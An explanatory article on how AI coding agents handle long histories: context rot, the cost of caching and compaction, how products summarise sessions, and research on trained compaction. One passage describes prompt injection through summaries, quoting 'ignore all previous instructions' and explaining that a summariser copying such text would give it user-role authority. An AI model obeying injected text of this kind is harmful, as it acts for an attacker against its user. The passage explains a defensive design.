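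Kim and colleagues also compared runs of the same task and found that those with longer contexts succeeded slightly more often (a correlation of +0.11). But that comparison mixes the nine models, and GPT-6 Astra both took the most steps on average and succeeded most. The correlation may therefore reflect the strength of the model rather than show that long contexts are harmless. No context group in the table exceeds 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the largest current windows.

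The agents also checked less per feature as the tasks grew. They looked at the working application about 35 times per missing feature when one feature was missing, and about 8 times per missing feature when eight were. A developer could easily mistake this for forgetting, because the agent misses behaviour it could have seen.

### An early mistake that carries forward

An agent that misreads the project at the start may build on that misreading for hours. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues had people examine 1,184 failed runs by terminal agents, covering seven models from 2025 and three harnesses. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive mistake by step 7. Half were past recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible signs of trouble by about step 16. At the roughly 1,700 tokens per call in the TraceLab logs, seven steps add only about 12,000 tokens,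 so context rot is unlikely to have caused most of these mistakes.

Mistakes also tend to cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. In the software projects, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Part of this gap may come from task difficulty, since a hard task produces many wrong steps whether or not one leads to the next. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of all runs that contained a mistake. Agents fixing software did better, solving 72% of their tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed mistakes they had overlooked.

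A conversation's history can hurt a model's performance long before it gets large. Şenol tested the effect of a model's own earlier replies on 48 maths problems that arrived in pieces, in conversations of at most nine turns. GPT-4o-mini solved 68.8% when its replies stayed in the history and 89.6% when it saw only the user's messages. The regression study likewise found that much of GPT-4o's loss occurred in the first three requests.

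### Faults and changes in the product

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault that looked much like context rot. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made Claude Code keep clearing it on every later turn. The agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Long sessions are more likely to include an hour's break, so a user could reasonably have blamed the session's length.

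Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after spending more than a week finding the cause. Two other changes lowered quality that spring. In March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model thinks before it answers, and it reversed that on 7 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write shorter messages, which lowered scores by 3% in one evaluation, and removed it four days later. The changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

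OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex and reached a different result. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports no single large fault, but it does report that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. OpenAI advised users to keep conversations small and focused, and removed some older hardware that had done slightly worse in tests. Session length was probably part of the problem here, although sessions with many compactions also contain more steps.

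The harness can cause similar symptoms by handling the history badly. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), mismatched settings caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The harness then kept only a short fragment of the history, so agents repeated work they had finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. A changed default can also matter. *OpenAI's Codex Context Cut Puts Enterprise AI Coding Workflows on Notice* reports that OpenAI reduced the default input window for GPT-5.6 in Codex from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, which makes compaction start earlier in the same task.

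### A three-way test

A developer can narrow down the cause by giving the agent the same request from three starting points:

1. The full history is a copy of the failing session, taken just before the request that went wrong, with the project files as they were at that moment.
2. The clean session has the same files but no history. A written brief gives the goal, the rules that still apply, the decisions so far and the command that runs the tests. The developer should write it from the original requirements and the current code, because a summary by the failing session may repeat its mistake.
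3. The earlier point is a copy of the conversation and the project from before the first mistake.

The request should describe the whole result the developer wants, because the copy from the earlier point has less of the work done. As in a padded-length sweep, all the runs should use the same model, reasoning effort and harness version, with automatic compaction off.

The earlier point is hard to find. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, visible trouble typically came about nine steps after the decisive mistake, so going back only to the first error message will often not be far enough. Models don't find the mistake reliably either. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested picked the right step in only 26.8% of the software runs. Running the project's tests on earlier saved versions can narrow the search, and the developer can then go back several more steps. In about 43% of the failed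 runs in Rahman and colleagues' study, no single mistake was decisive. For such a session, the only useful comparison is between the full history and the clean session.

Restoring the source files may not fully return a project to its earlier state. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that an agent may also install packages, fill databases, change settings and start services. Unless these changes are also undone, some of the later work remains.

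Each starting point needs several runs, and tests should decide whether each run succeeded. Agreement between runs can't replace tests. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% in Şenol's long conversations, agreement among its repeated answers to the same question fell only from 79% to 64%, and the text of its replies became slightly more alike. Five runs per starting point are enough to detect only large differences. If two starting points were equally good and five of their ten runs passed, those passes would split 4 to 1 or wider by chance about 21% of the time. With ten runs each and ten passes in total, a split of 8 to 2 or wider would happen only about 2% of the time.

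None of the experiments above used all three starting points on coding work, so the explanations in this table are inferences. "Passes" means most runs succeed.

| Full history | Clean session | Earlier point | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The later history does harm, through its length, its content or the way the harness handles it | Lengthen the earlier copy |
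| Fails | Fails | Passes | The mistake is in the files, or the brief leaves something out | Start a clean session with the earlier files |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The earlier point is already too late, or its history is already too long | Go back further |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The task is too hard or unclear, or the product has changed | Split the task, and rerun an old one that used to pass |
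| Passes | Fails | Passes or fails | The history holds something the brief lacks | Add it to the brief |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The first failure was probably bad luck | None |

The first row needs the extra check most, though people usually read it as proof of context rot. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) reports that all six models it tested did better with a fresh start once repeated debugging had lost its effect. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, rose from 72.6% to 82.8%. Its explanation is that the models had been stuck on a failing approach, which can also happen in a short conversation.

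To test whether length or content is the cause, the developer can pad the earlier copy with unrelated project files, as in a sweep, until it is as long as the full history. If the padded copy fails about as often as the full history, length alone is enough to cause the problem. If it still passes, the cause is more likely to be a mistake or outdated text in the later part of the session. A fault like Anthropic's would also produce the first row, and padding the earlier copy would not reveal it unless that copy had also been idle for an hour. Repeating the test after an update, or with an older version of the harness, can expose such a fault.

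When all three starting points fail, the developer can rerun a few tasks that the agent used to solve reliably, each in a clean session. If the agent still solves them, the current task is probably too hard or too vague. If it now fails them, the developer should look for a change in the model, the settings or the project's environment before changing how they manage the history.

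## When to continue, restart or shorten a session

A developer can change a session's history after any turn, without waiting for the session to fail. What they include in the next request affects both the model's output and the cost.

### Five choices after a turn

Anthropic's *Using Claude Code* (2026), a guide by Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team, lists five options and the conditions that favour each.

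| Choice | What the model receives next | When Anthropic recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The whole history and the new message | The task is the same and the history still matters |
| Go back (`/rewind`) | The history up to an earlier message | The agent took a wrong approach |
| Clear (`/clear`) | A brief from the user, with no history | A new task begins |
| Summarise (`/compact`) | A summary of the session | The task continues, but old debugging and exploration fill the history |
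| Delegate to a subagent | The history and the subagent's report | The next step will produce a lot of output, and only the conclusion matters |

A developer who has just built a feature and now wants documentation for it may do better to continue the session, even though documentation is a new task, because the assistant would have to read the same files again in a new session.

Instead of correcting the agent, a developer can return to an earlier point in the session. If the agent reads five files and then tries an approach that fails, the developer can go back to just after the file reads and name the approach to avoid. This keeps the file contents in the conversation and removes the failed attempt. Laban and colleagues' results support this approach, since GPT-4o did worse with the same details when its own wrong answers were still in the conversation.

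With `/clear`, the user chooses what context to carry over, such as a constraint, two important files and an approach already ruled out. With `/compact`, the model writes a summary instead, which is less work for the user and may include something they would have forgotten. But the summary is written before the user's next request, so it may leave out something that request depends on. Anthropic gives the example of a long debugging session that is summarized automatically, after which the user asks about a different warning that came up along the way. The summary may have left that warning out. Users can reduce this risk by running `/compact` early and stating what comes next.

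The guide is advice from the product's own developers and reports no measurements for any of the five choices. The costs of those choices are easier to check.

### How prompt caching affects the price

The prompt cache saves money only when a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the provider must reprocess everything that follows a change. Claude Code therefore puts the text that changes least first, starting with the system prompt and tool definitions, then the project's instructions, then the conversation.

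Continuing a session only adds text at the end, so the provider can reuse its cache of everything before it. Going back to an earlier point also keeps the cache, because the provider has already stored that shorter history as part of the longer one. A subagent builds its own cache and leaves the main session's intact. Summarising replaces the conversation, so the provider has to cache the new version.

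Switching models in the middle of a task makes the next request reprocess the whole history, because each model has its own cache. On most models, changing the effort level has the same effect. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* suggests making either switch right after a compaction, when much of the cache is already lost.

In August 2026, Tech Adventures in Business Central's *Context is a voting chamber* (2026) listed these prices for Claude Opus 5:

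| Type of token | Price per million |
|---|---:|
| New input | $5.00 |
| Output | $25.00 |
| Writing to a five-minute cache | $6.25 |
| Writing to a one-hour cache | $10.00 |
| Reading from the cache | $0.50 |

The same article gives the example of a ten-step session that ends with 23,000 tokens of context. The ten calls re-read about 119,000 cached tokens in total for roughly six cents, so the cost of re-reading a short session doesn't justify a restart.

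### The cost of a long history

With a 300,000-token history, every further request costs $0.15 just to re-read the cached text. Suppose the user replaces that history with a 20,000-token context that includes an 8,000-token summary. At the five-minute cache price, the change has three costs:

- The model reads the 300,000 tokens once more to write the summary, for $0.15.
- The 8,000-token summary costs $0.20 as output.
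- The first request afterwards writes the 20,000-token context to the cache, for $0.125.

The total is $0.475, and re-reading the context costs only $0.01 on each later request. The table shows the running total without the cost of the new text that each request adds, because that cost is the same either way. The last column assumes that the user clears the session and writes a brief that also results in a 20,000-token context.

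| Requests so far | Continue | Summarise | Clear, with the user's brief |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $0.150 | $0.475 | $0.125 |
| 2 | $0.300 | $0.485 | $0.135 |
| 3 | $0.450 | $0.495 | $0.145 |
| 4 | $0.600 | $0.505 | $0.155 |
| 20 | $3.000 | $0.665 | $0.315 |

The savings from the summary cover its cost by the fourth request. Claude Code can usually keep its system prompt and tool definitions in the cache through a compaction. If those make up 12,000 of the 20,000 tokens, the savings cover the cost by the third request.

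Rereading files delays the break-even point. If the agent needs one extra request to reload 30,000 tokens of source code, the summary becomes cheaper only at the sixth useful request, and the user's brief becomes cheaper at the third.

With a history of *H* tokens, a new context of *C* tokens and a summary of *S* tokens, the two options cost the same after

*n* = (*Hr* + *So* + *C*(*w* − *r*)) / ((*H* − *C*)*r*)

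requests, where *r*, *w* and *o* are the prices of a cache read, a cache write and output. The example gives *n* = 3.3. The read price *r* has a large effect, because it determines how much a shorter history saves on each request. In the Claude Code changelog, Anthropic (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 for input, $40 for output and only $0.20 for cache reads. If a five-minute cache write costs 1.25 times the input price, as it does for Opus 5, the same summary doesn't pay for itself until the eleventh request. On Fable 5.2, cost alone is a weak reason to shorten a session whose cache is still active.

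The summary is cheap only if its request begins with the same text as the conversation. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* warns developers against the obvious design, a separate call with its own short system prompt and no tools. That request would match nothing in the cache, so reading the 300,000 tokens would cost $1.50 rather than $0.15.

Restarting a real session seems to take more than 20,000 tokens. *Claude Code Auto Compact Across 15 Agents* (Raja, 2026) compared what a group of agents spent after a compaction and after a fresh start. Raja converted all tokens to their equivalent in new input tokens, counting a cached token as a tenth and an output token as five. For agents that managed projects or checked work, the first call after a compaction had a median cost of 141,000 of these units, or about $0.71 at Opus 5 prices. The first call after a fresh start had a median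 cost of 89,000 units. Over 20 calls, the fresh start cost 13% less, but for agents that coordinated several projects the two cost the same.

These figures don't count the summary or the written handoff, and the 20-call medians are based on only 21 to 42 fresh starts. Raja then had one project manager agent clear its session between tasks for a week. Its token use fell by 44%, but token use also fell by 37% and 25% for two other managers that didn't do this. Several settings changed that week, and Raja found no clear savings.

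### Returning after a break

A cache entry expires after a period without requests, and each request that uses it restarts that period. Claude Code requests a one-hour cache for the main conversation of subscribers within their plan's limits. For users who pay by API key, the default is five minutes. Once the entry expires, the provider must process the whole history again.

The table gives the cost of returning to the 300,000-token session after its cache has expired, up to and including the first request. It excludes the reply's cost and assumes the provider charges the normal input price for the tokens read to produce the late summary.

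| Developer's choice | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
|---|---:|---:|
| Continue with the full history | $1.88 | $3.00 |
| Summarise after returning | $1.83 | $1.90 |
| Summarise before leaving | $0.48 | $0.55 |
| Clear and write a brief | $0.13 | $0.20 |

Once the cache has expired, summarising the session is cheaper from the first request than continuing it. Summarising before leaving is cheaper still, as Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* advises, but the developer risks spending $0.35 on a summary of a session they never return to.

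Since October 2026, Claude Code has been able to summarise idle conversations automatically. *Claude Code Prompt Caching* describes this feature, idle compaction, which runs after about 54 minutes without a request, just before the one-hour cache expires. It is on by default, but only for conversations with at least 200,000 tokens and a one-hour cache. In the terminal, the computer must also be awake at that moment. On 30 October, Anthropic extended the feature to VS Code and the desktop app, where the next message uses the summary only if the cache has expired.

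Idle compaction saves money but loses detail. When a developer returns from lunch, the agent may no longer have the exact error message or the failed approach from that morning. Setting `idleCompaction` to `false` turns the feature off, which may be worth the $3.00 in a long debugging session.

### Automatic thresholds

A harness also compacts when the context reaches a set size, whatever the agent is doing. According to oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.334* (2026), the release of 1 December 2026 set the default compaction window to about 400,000 tokens on many current million-token models. The change arrived in stages, and some users were offered it after updating. The documentation that Raja quotes puts the trigger at about 367,000 tokens for that setting. Users can change the window with the `/autocompact` command. In Codex, the comparable limit for GPT-6.1 Sol is the 500,000-token default context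 that OpenAI introduced in October.

According to the documentation, the reason to compact sooner is that later requests are smaller. Spletzer (2026), in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, reads the change as a sign that Anthropic also sees quality fall beyond a certain length. Spletzer treats 400,000 tokens as a budget, reserves the rest of the window for the occasional huge log, and tries to stay under 200,000. This is one developer's habit, and no test results support it.

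The new default is also 40% of a million tokens, which matches the rule of thumb that NStarX's *1M Token Context Window* traces to the developer Dex Horthy. A fixed percentage makes sense only if models with larger windows can use proportionally more text. Wang and Sun's experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since a larger window did not significantly help models keep track of updated values.

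A single threshold may not suit every kind of work. With a 200,000-token window, Raja's coordinating agents compacted a median of 14 times per session, project-manager agents twice and short-lived coding agents once. Raja now gives the coordinators 200,000 tokens and the others 400,000, but did not measure whether either setting made the work better or cheaper.

### What happened at four window sizes

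In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much managing the history matters at different window sizes. They built one harness and capped its context at 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens. Four open models attempted 500 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The models were Mistral-Medium-3.5 and three versions of Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters.

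In one setting, the harness did not shorten the history, and a run that outgrew the window ended with an error. Of the four settings that did shorten it, one masked old tool output, replacing it with a short placeholder, and another also let the model fetch the masked text back. A third used summaries. The fourth combined all of these in stages, masking old output once the history reached 60% of the usable window and summarising only if it still exceeded 85%.

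The table averages the four models' results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Window in tokens | Solved, no management | Solved, staged management | Cost per task, staged |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32,000 | 10.0% | 45.7% | $0.94 |
| 64,000 | 34.3% | 49.3% | $1.14 |
| 96,000 | 45.2% | 50.9% | $1.30 |
| 128,000 | 48.1% | 50.9% | $1.48 |

The four management methods improved on doing nothing by an average of 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window and 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Most of the gain came from runs that would otherwise have hit the limit. Without management, 78.7% of runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest, while no managed run overflowed. On the command-line tasks, the gain shrank from 9.5 points to 2.8.

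The effect also depended on the model. At 128,000 tokens, staged management raised the largest Nemotron's score from 59.8% to 65.8%, but the smallest's only from 24.8% to 25.2%. The smallest model's runs were shorter, with a median of about 40 turns against more than 70, so it had less history to manage. A few managed settings scored slightly below the unmanaged one, but none of these drops was statistically significant. For example, the smallest model scored 23.2% with masking at 96,000 tokens, against 24.0% unmanaged.

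The four methods solved similar numbers of tasks, and the staged one had the lowest average cost at every window size. The models rarely used the tool for fetching masked text, and having it did not raise their success rate.

The last two columns help in deciding how early to compact. Halving the window from 128,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the score by less than two points and cut spending by 23%, while halving it again lowered the score by nearly four more points. The spending figures use plain input and output prices, so the saving would probably be smaller with a prompt cache, which makes old text cheap to re-read. The results don't show whether 400,000 tokens is a better threshold than a million, because no run went beyond 128,000 tokens and every task was a separate job of at most 300 steps.

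### When the model decides

A threshold can trigger halfway through an investigation, while the agent still needs the details. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained a model to choose the moment itself, for example after finding the cause of a bug and before fixing it. The base was Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and it learned in two stages:

1. The model worked on 379 tasks while a stronger model, GPT-5.5-Codex, reviewed each step. If the agent compacted at a bad time, left something important out of its summary or repeated a finished search, the reviewer replaced that step before it ran. The researchers then trained the model on 1,052 of these corrected runs.
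2. The model made eight attempts at each of a new set of tasks. The only reward was whether the final code passed the tests, so good compaction paid off only when it helped solve the task.

The result was compared with other ways of triggering compaction, all on the same base model. In the two threshold methods, the harness compacted at 16,000 tokens. The other methods ran with a 256,000-token window that no run filled.

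| Method | What triggers compaction | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full history | Nothing | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Fixed threshold | Length | 28.8% | 18.6% |
| CompactionRL, which trains the model to work and to summarise | Length | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| SelfCompact, which gives the model a written rubric | The model | 31.7% | 20.6% |
| SWE-Compressor, trained on runs with compactions inserted afterwards | The model | 31.0% | 20.1% |
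| AutoCompact, first stage only | The model | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, both stages | The model | 39.6% | 24.5% |

Most of these differences are small. The rubric's gain of 1.3 points amounts to six or seven of the 500 bug fixes, which could be chance. The loss from the fixed threshold is weak evidence about current products, because the 16,000-token threshold is barely more than the 12,800 tokens that Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up.

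Only the full AutoCompact training made a large difference, and much of the gain probably came from better coding. To check, Zhang and colleagues ran the trained model again and ignored its requests to compact. With a budget of $4.00 per task, carrying out the compactions added 1.9 points. At $0.10 it added 19.9, because a short history let the agent do more work before the budget ran out. For this model, the main benefit of compacting at the right time was lower cost.

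In the researchers' early trials, the base model rarely compacted before the limit, even when its prompt included rules for when to do so. After the first training stage it compacted on 44.3% of tasks, and after the second on 58.5%.

Choosing a good moment to summarize didn't guarantee a usable summary. In one run after the first training stage, the model noted an unresolved syntax error in its summary but then planned to finish the task, and the code it submitted failed with a syntax error. On the same task, the fully trained model wrote a summary that planned to check the edits first, and its code passed.

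The trained model also beat the base model at every budget when both had forced compaction at 16,000 tokens as a fallback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Claude Code and Codex could combine their length limits with learned timing in the same way, but they haven't tested this in either product. For now, users can come closest by running `/compact` by hand at the end of a stage.

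## How a coding assistant summarises its own history

Compaction works much the same way whether a token limit, the model or the user's `/compact` command starts it. Products differ in how much of the history they give the model that writes the summary, and in what the agent gets back besides the summary.

### The steps in Pi

Pi's *Compaction Reference* sets out the whole procedure:

1. Pi checks the size of the context before each new user message and after each batch of tool calls. It compacts when fewer than 16,384 tokens of the window are free, which in a 200,000-token window means above 183,616 tokens.
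2. It counts back from the newest message until it reaches 20,000 tokens, and keeps those messages word for word. The cut normally falls at a user message and never separates a tool call from its output.
3. It converts the older messages to plain text, with a label for each speaker, so that the model won't treat them as a conversation to continue. It leaves out the model's reasoning and shortens every tool output to 2,000 characters.
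4. It sends this text to a model and requests a summary under fixed headings.
5. It builds the next request from the system prompt, the tool definitions, the summary and the kept messages.

The old messages stay in the session file on disk, but the model no longer receives them.

The harness needs free space because the request for a summary and the summary itself must both fit in the window. *Codex compression/compaction* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026), a reading of Codex's source code from March, describes how Codex handles a history that is already too long. With models from providers other than OpenAI, Codex drops the oldest items one at a time until the request fits, so those items never reach the summariser.

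### A session before and after

Suppose a developer asks Pi to make `tenant` a required second argument of `get_user` and to leave the audit log's format alone. The agent first gives `tenant` a default value. The developer rejects this, because a default would hide callers that omit the argument. The agent then updates six of the seven callers, and the developer asks it to finish with `billing.py`. It edits that file and runs the billing tests, and one fails. The developer now runs `/compact`.

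The token counts below are invented and assume four characters per token.

| Part of the context, oldest first | Tokens before | Sent to the summariser | Sent with the next request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System prompt and tool definitions | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Original request | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Contents of five source files | 24,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Rejected attempt and the developer's objection | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
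| Log of the full test suite | 12,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Edits to six callers | 3,900 | 3,900 | 0 |
| Request about `billing.py` and the work since | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Summary | – | – | 500 |
| **Total** | **66,000** | **10,000** | **23,500** |

With Pi's headings, the summary might look like this:

| Heading | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make `tenant` a required second argument of `get_user` |
| Constraints & Preferences | Do not change the audit log's format |
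| Progress | Done: the definition in `users.py` and six callers |
| Key Decisions | No default for `tenant`, because it would hide callers that omit it |
| Next Steps | Update `billing.py`, then run the full test suite |
| Critical Context | The tests need the local database |
| File lists | Read: `config.py`. Modified: `users.py` and the six callers' files |

The summary covers only the messages before the last request, so it still lists `billing.py` as unfinished, although the kept messages show that the agent has already edited the file. The summary also keeps the reason for having no default value, which matters because that reason can't be learned from the code alone.

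Truncation is worse for the test log, because many test runners print their failures at the end and the summariser received only the first 2,000 characters. A developer who needs the names of the failing tests should have the agent write them down before compacting.

### What each product sends, keeps and reloads

The table's entries for Claude Code and Pi are based on their documentation. The Codex and Gemini CLI entries are based mainly on source code from March 2026. The OpenCode entry is based on two readings of its source code, the older from December 2025.

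| Product | What the summariser receives | Kept word for word | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | Older messages, with tool output shortened | Newest 20,000 tokens | Lists of files read and modified |
| Codex with other providers' models | The whole history | The user's newest messages, up to 20,000 tokens | Permissions, working directory and similar settings |
| Codex with OpenAI's models | The whole history, on OpenAI's servers | The user's messages, among other items | The same settings |
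| Claude Code | The whole conversation | None of the conversation, by default | Instruction files and up to five source files |
| Gemini CLI | Roughly the oldest 70% | Roughly the newest 30%, with very large tool outputs shortened | Working directory, operating system and date |
| OpenCode | The history, after the harness has removed old tool output | None of the conversation | An instruction to continue |

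Gemini CLI has changed since. Its July version includes a graph-based method for condensing the context, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven harnesses.

Keeping recent messages preserves the details of the agent's current work, such as the error it is about to fix. Codex keeps the user's messages, which preserves the requirements. In the example, the request to leave the audit log alone would remain in the developer's own words even if the model left it out of the summary.

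After summarising its history, Claude Code recovers details from disk. According to Anthropic, it re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If a file is over 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its path, so the reloaded files take up at most 25,000 tokens. The agent then has the current version of an edited file instead of copies from before the change. But a recently modified file isn't always the one the next step needs, and large files take the most tokens to read again.

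After Claude Code summarises a conversation, it reloads the instruction file in the project's root folder. Rules tied to particular files are summarised with the rest of the conversation and reloaded only when the agent next works on a matching file. A rule that must hold for the whole session therefore belongs in the root file.

### The prompt and the message that follows

Most of the prompts request similar information. Codex's prompt calls for progress and decisions, constraints and preferences, remaining work, and any data needed to continue. *Gemini CLI context compression* (sam-saffron-jarvis, 2026) describes a longer prompt with seven headings, including one for what changed in each file and why. Before writing the summary, the model works through the history in a private scratchpad.

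Gemini CLI's prompt also tells the model to ignore any commands it finds in the history. A file or web page that the agent read earlier may contain text such as "ignore all previous instructions". If the summariser copied that text into the summary, the agent would receive it in a message with the user's role. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's API, a message's role indicates how much weight the model should give it. A careless summary could therefore give hostile text more authority than it had as tool output.

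After the model drafts a summary, Gemini CLI asks it to look for missing file paths, tool results and constraints, and to rewrite the summary if needed. It then counts the tokens and discards the result if the new history is longer than the old one. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) found that only Gemini CLI, of 13 open-source agents, checked its own summaries. The check requires a second model call and relies on the same model that made the omissions. No short summary of several hundred thousand tokens can guarantee that nothing is lost, although Google's *Gemini CLI core* describes the compression as "designed to be lossless in terms of the information conveyed".

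The agent also needs an explanation for its shortened history. Codex's readable summaries begin with a notice that another language model started the task, followed by advice to build on its work and avoid repeating it. Gemini CLI puts the summary in a user message and adds a scripted reply in which the model acknowledges it. *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025) notes that OpenCode follows an automatic compaction with a message telling the agent to continue if it has next steps. Without such a message, an agent interrupted partway through its work might stop and wait for the user.

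### Guiding the summary

Users can influence the summary by adding instructions. In Claude Code, `/compact focus on the auth bug fix` directs the model to favour that part of the session, and Pi accepts instructions in the same way. Claude Code's `/rewind` menu can also summarise only the messages before or after a chosen point. Amp had no automatic compaction in December 2025. Its users instead stated the goal of their next task, and a second model extracted the relevant parts of the old conversation for use in a new one.

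Guidance has two limits. In the example, asking Pi to "keep the names of the failing tests" would not work if those names came after the first 2,000 characters of the log. Most compactions also happen while the agent is working, when nobody is there to type an instruction. The remaining option is to let the model choose when to compact, as the open-source agent Cline does with a tool for requesting a summary. The harness in *CTXAgent* (2026) also does this.

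### The same model or a cheaper one

OpenCode can use a cheaper model to write the summary, while Gemini CLI uses a model from the same family as the one in the conversation. Codex uses the same model as the conversation.

Summarising with a cheaper model saves less than the model's price suggests, because it can't use the conversation's prompt cache. Opus 5 can read a 300,000-token history from that cache for $0.15. Pi deliberately gives up the cache by sending a separate request with its own system prompt. Earendil points out that this lets Pi use any model without an extra penalty. Suppose Pi summarises 280,000 of those tokens, tool output makes up 80% of them, and shortening removes 90% of the tool output. The request then has about 78,000 tokens and costs $0.39 at Opus 5's full price. Another model's input price would have to be less than 40% of Opus 5's for this request to cost less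 than the cached one.

The summariser's quality also affects the work that follows. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the open model GLM-4.7-Flash attempted bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified while different models wrote its summaries. It solved 50.5% with its own summaries, 55.5% with those of Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with those of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gap between best and worst is 6.5 points, or 13 tasks if the test used the same 200-task sample as the paper's main results. That is too few for a precise estimate, although the gap appeared with an average of only about one compaction per run. If a bad summary leads to even a few extra model calls on a 300,000-token session, the cost of those calls cancels the saving from a cheaper summariser.

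### Readable summaries and OpenAI's encrypted item

Early versions of Codex produced a readable summary when the user ran `/compact`. Codex now sends the history to a special OpenAI endpoint, which returns a shorter list of items to replace it. One of these items is encrypted. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, it carries forward earlier state and reasoning in fewer tokens and is "not intended to be human-interpretable".

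The encrypted item may preserve reasoning that a text summary would leave out. OpenAI does not show users a model's full reasoning, but its servers can decrypt it for later requests. The guide does not indicate how much better an agent works with the encrypted item than with an ordinary summary of the same length.

The practical advantages of a readable summary are easier to confirm. The developer can open it, notice that it leaves out the audit log and mention the log in the next message. Pi stores its summaries as plain text, so they remain usable if the developer switches to another company's model. Some harnesses support both readable summaries and the model provider's own compaction. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, uses the provider's compaction where it exists and otherwise falls back on a written summary, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

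### When a summary is itself summarised

A long session may compact several times, and each new summary has to incorporate the previous one. In the example, Pi's second compaction would start at the `billing.py` request, the first message it had kept. The model would receive the old summary and the messages starting there, and write one new summary. This would summarise the 20,000 tokens that the first compaction kept word for word. The file lists are safer, because Pi's code collects the paths from the tool calls and carries the earlier lists forward.

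Gemini CLI searches the history for an earlier summary and, if it finds one, prompts the model to merge everything still relevant into the new one. Codex, in its readable version, lets the model read the previous summary but leaves it out when rebuilding the history, so only the latest summary remains.

In all three, a detail that the first summary omits is usually missing from later ones too, because the summariser no longer receives the original messages. If each compaction had a 90% chance of preserving a given detail, the detail would have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving four compactions and a 23% chance of surviving 14, the median for Raja's coordinating agents. Real losses are probably less regular. A constraint with its own heading is easy to copy from one summary to the next, but the exact wording of an error message may be lost in the first compaction.

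Codex's copies of the user's messages don't decay in this way because the harness makes them, not the model. However, the harness keeps at most 20,000 tokens of these messages, starting from the newest, so a long log that the user pastes in can push out the original request. After a manual compaction, Codex warns that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate, and recommends starting a new thread where possible.

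### Training on the final result

Several companies now train models to work across compactions. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from 2025, and Cursor's Composer as examples. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes the models it ran in Codex, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex, as trained to continue from one context window to the next. Open research models show in more detail how such training works and its benefits.

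Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Compaction was part of every long attempt:

1. The agent worked within a budget of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on the model.
2. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remained, the same model wrote a summary.
3. The agent continued from the summary and its last two steps, with at most three compactions per attempt.
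4. Tests on the final code decided the reward, which applied to the summaries as well as to the work.

Summaries had no separate score, because a hand-written measure might reward details that don't help the agent continue. The shared reward needed two adjustments to be usable. Every token counted equally, so attempts with more compactions did not count for more, and earlier parts of an attempt received less credit because they were further from the result.

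The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with compaction switched on during the test. Reinforcement learning is abbreviated to RL.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No further training | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| RL without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
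| RL with compaction, summaries not trained | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| RL with compaction, summaries trained | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Most of the gain on the bug fixes came from practising on compacted histories, which raised the smaller model's score by 4.0 points. Training its summaries added only 1.5 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. Training the summaries made the larger difference on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, at 7.8 and 4.5 points. The trained summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, whereas they became shorter in the version that did not train them.

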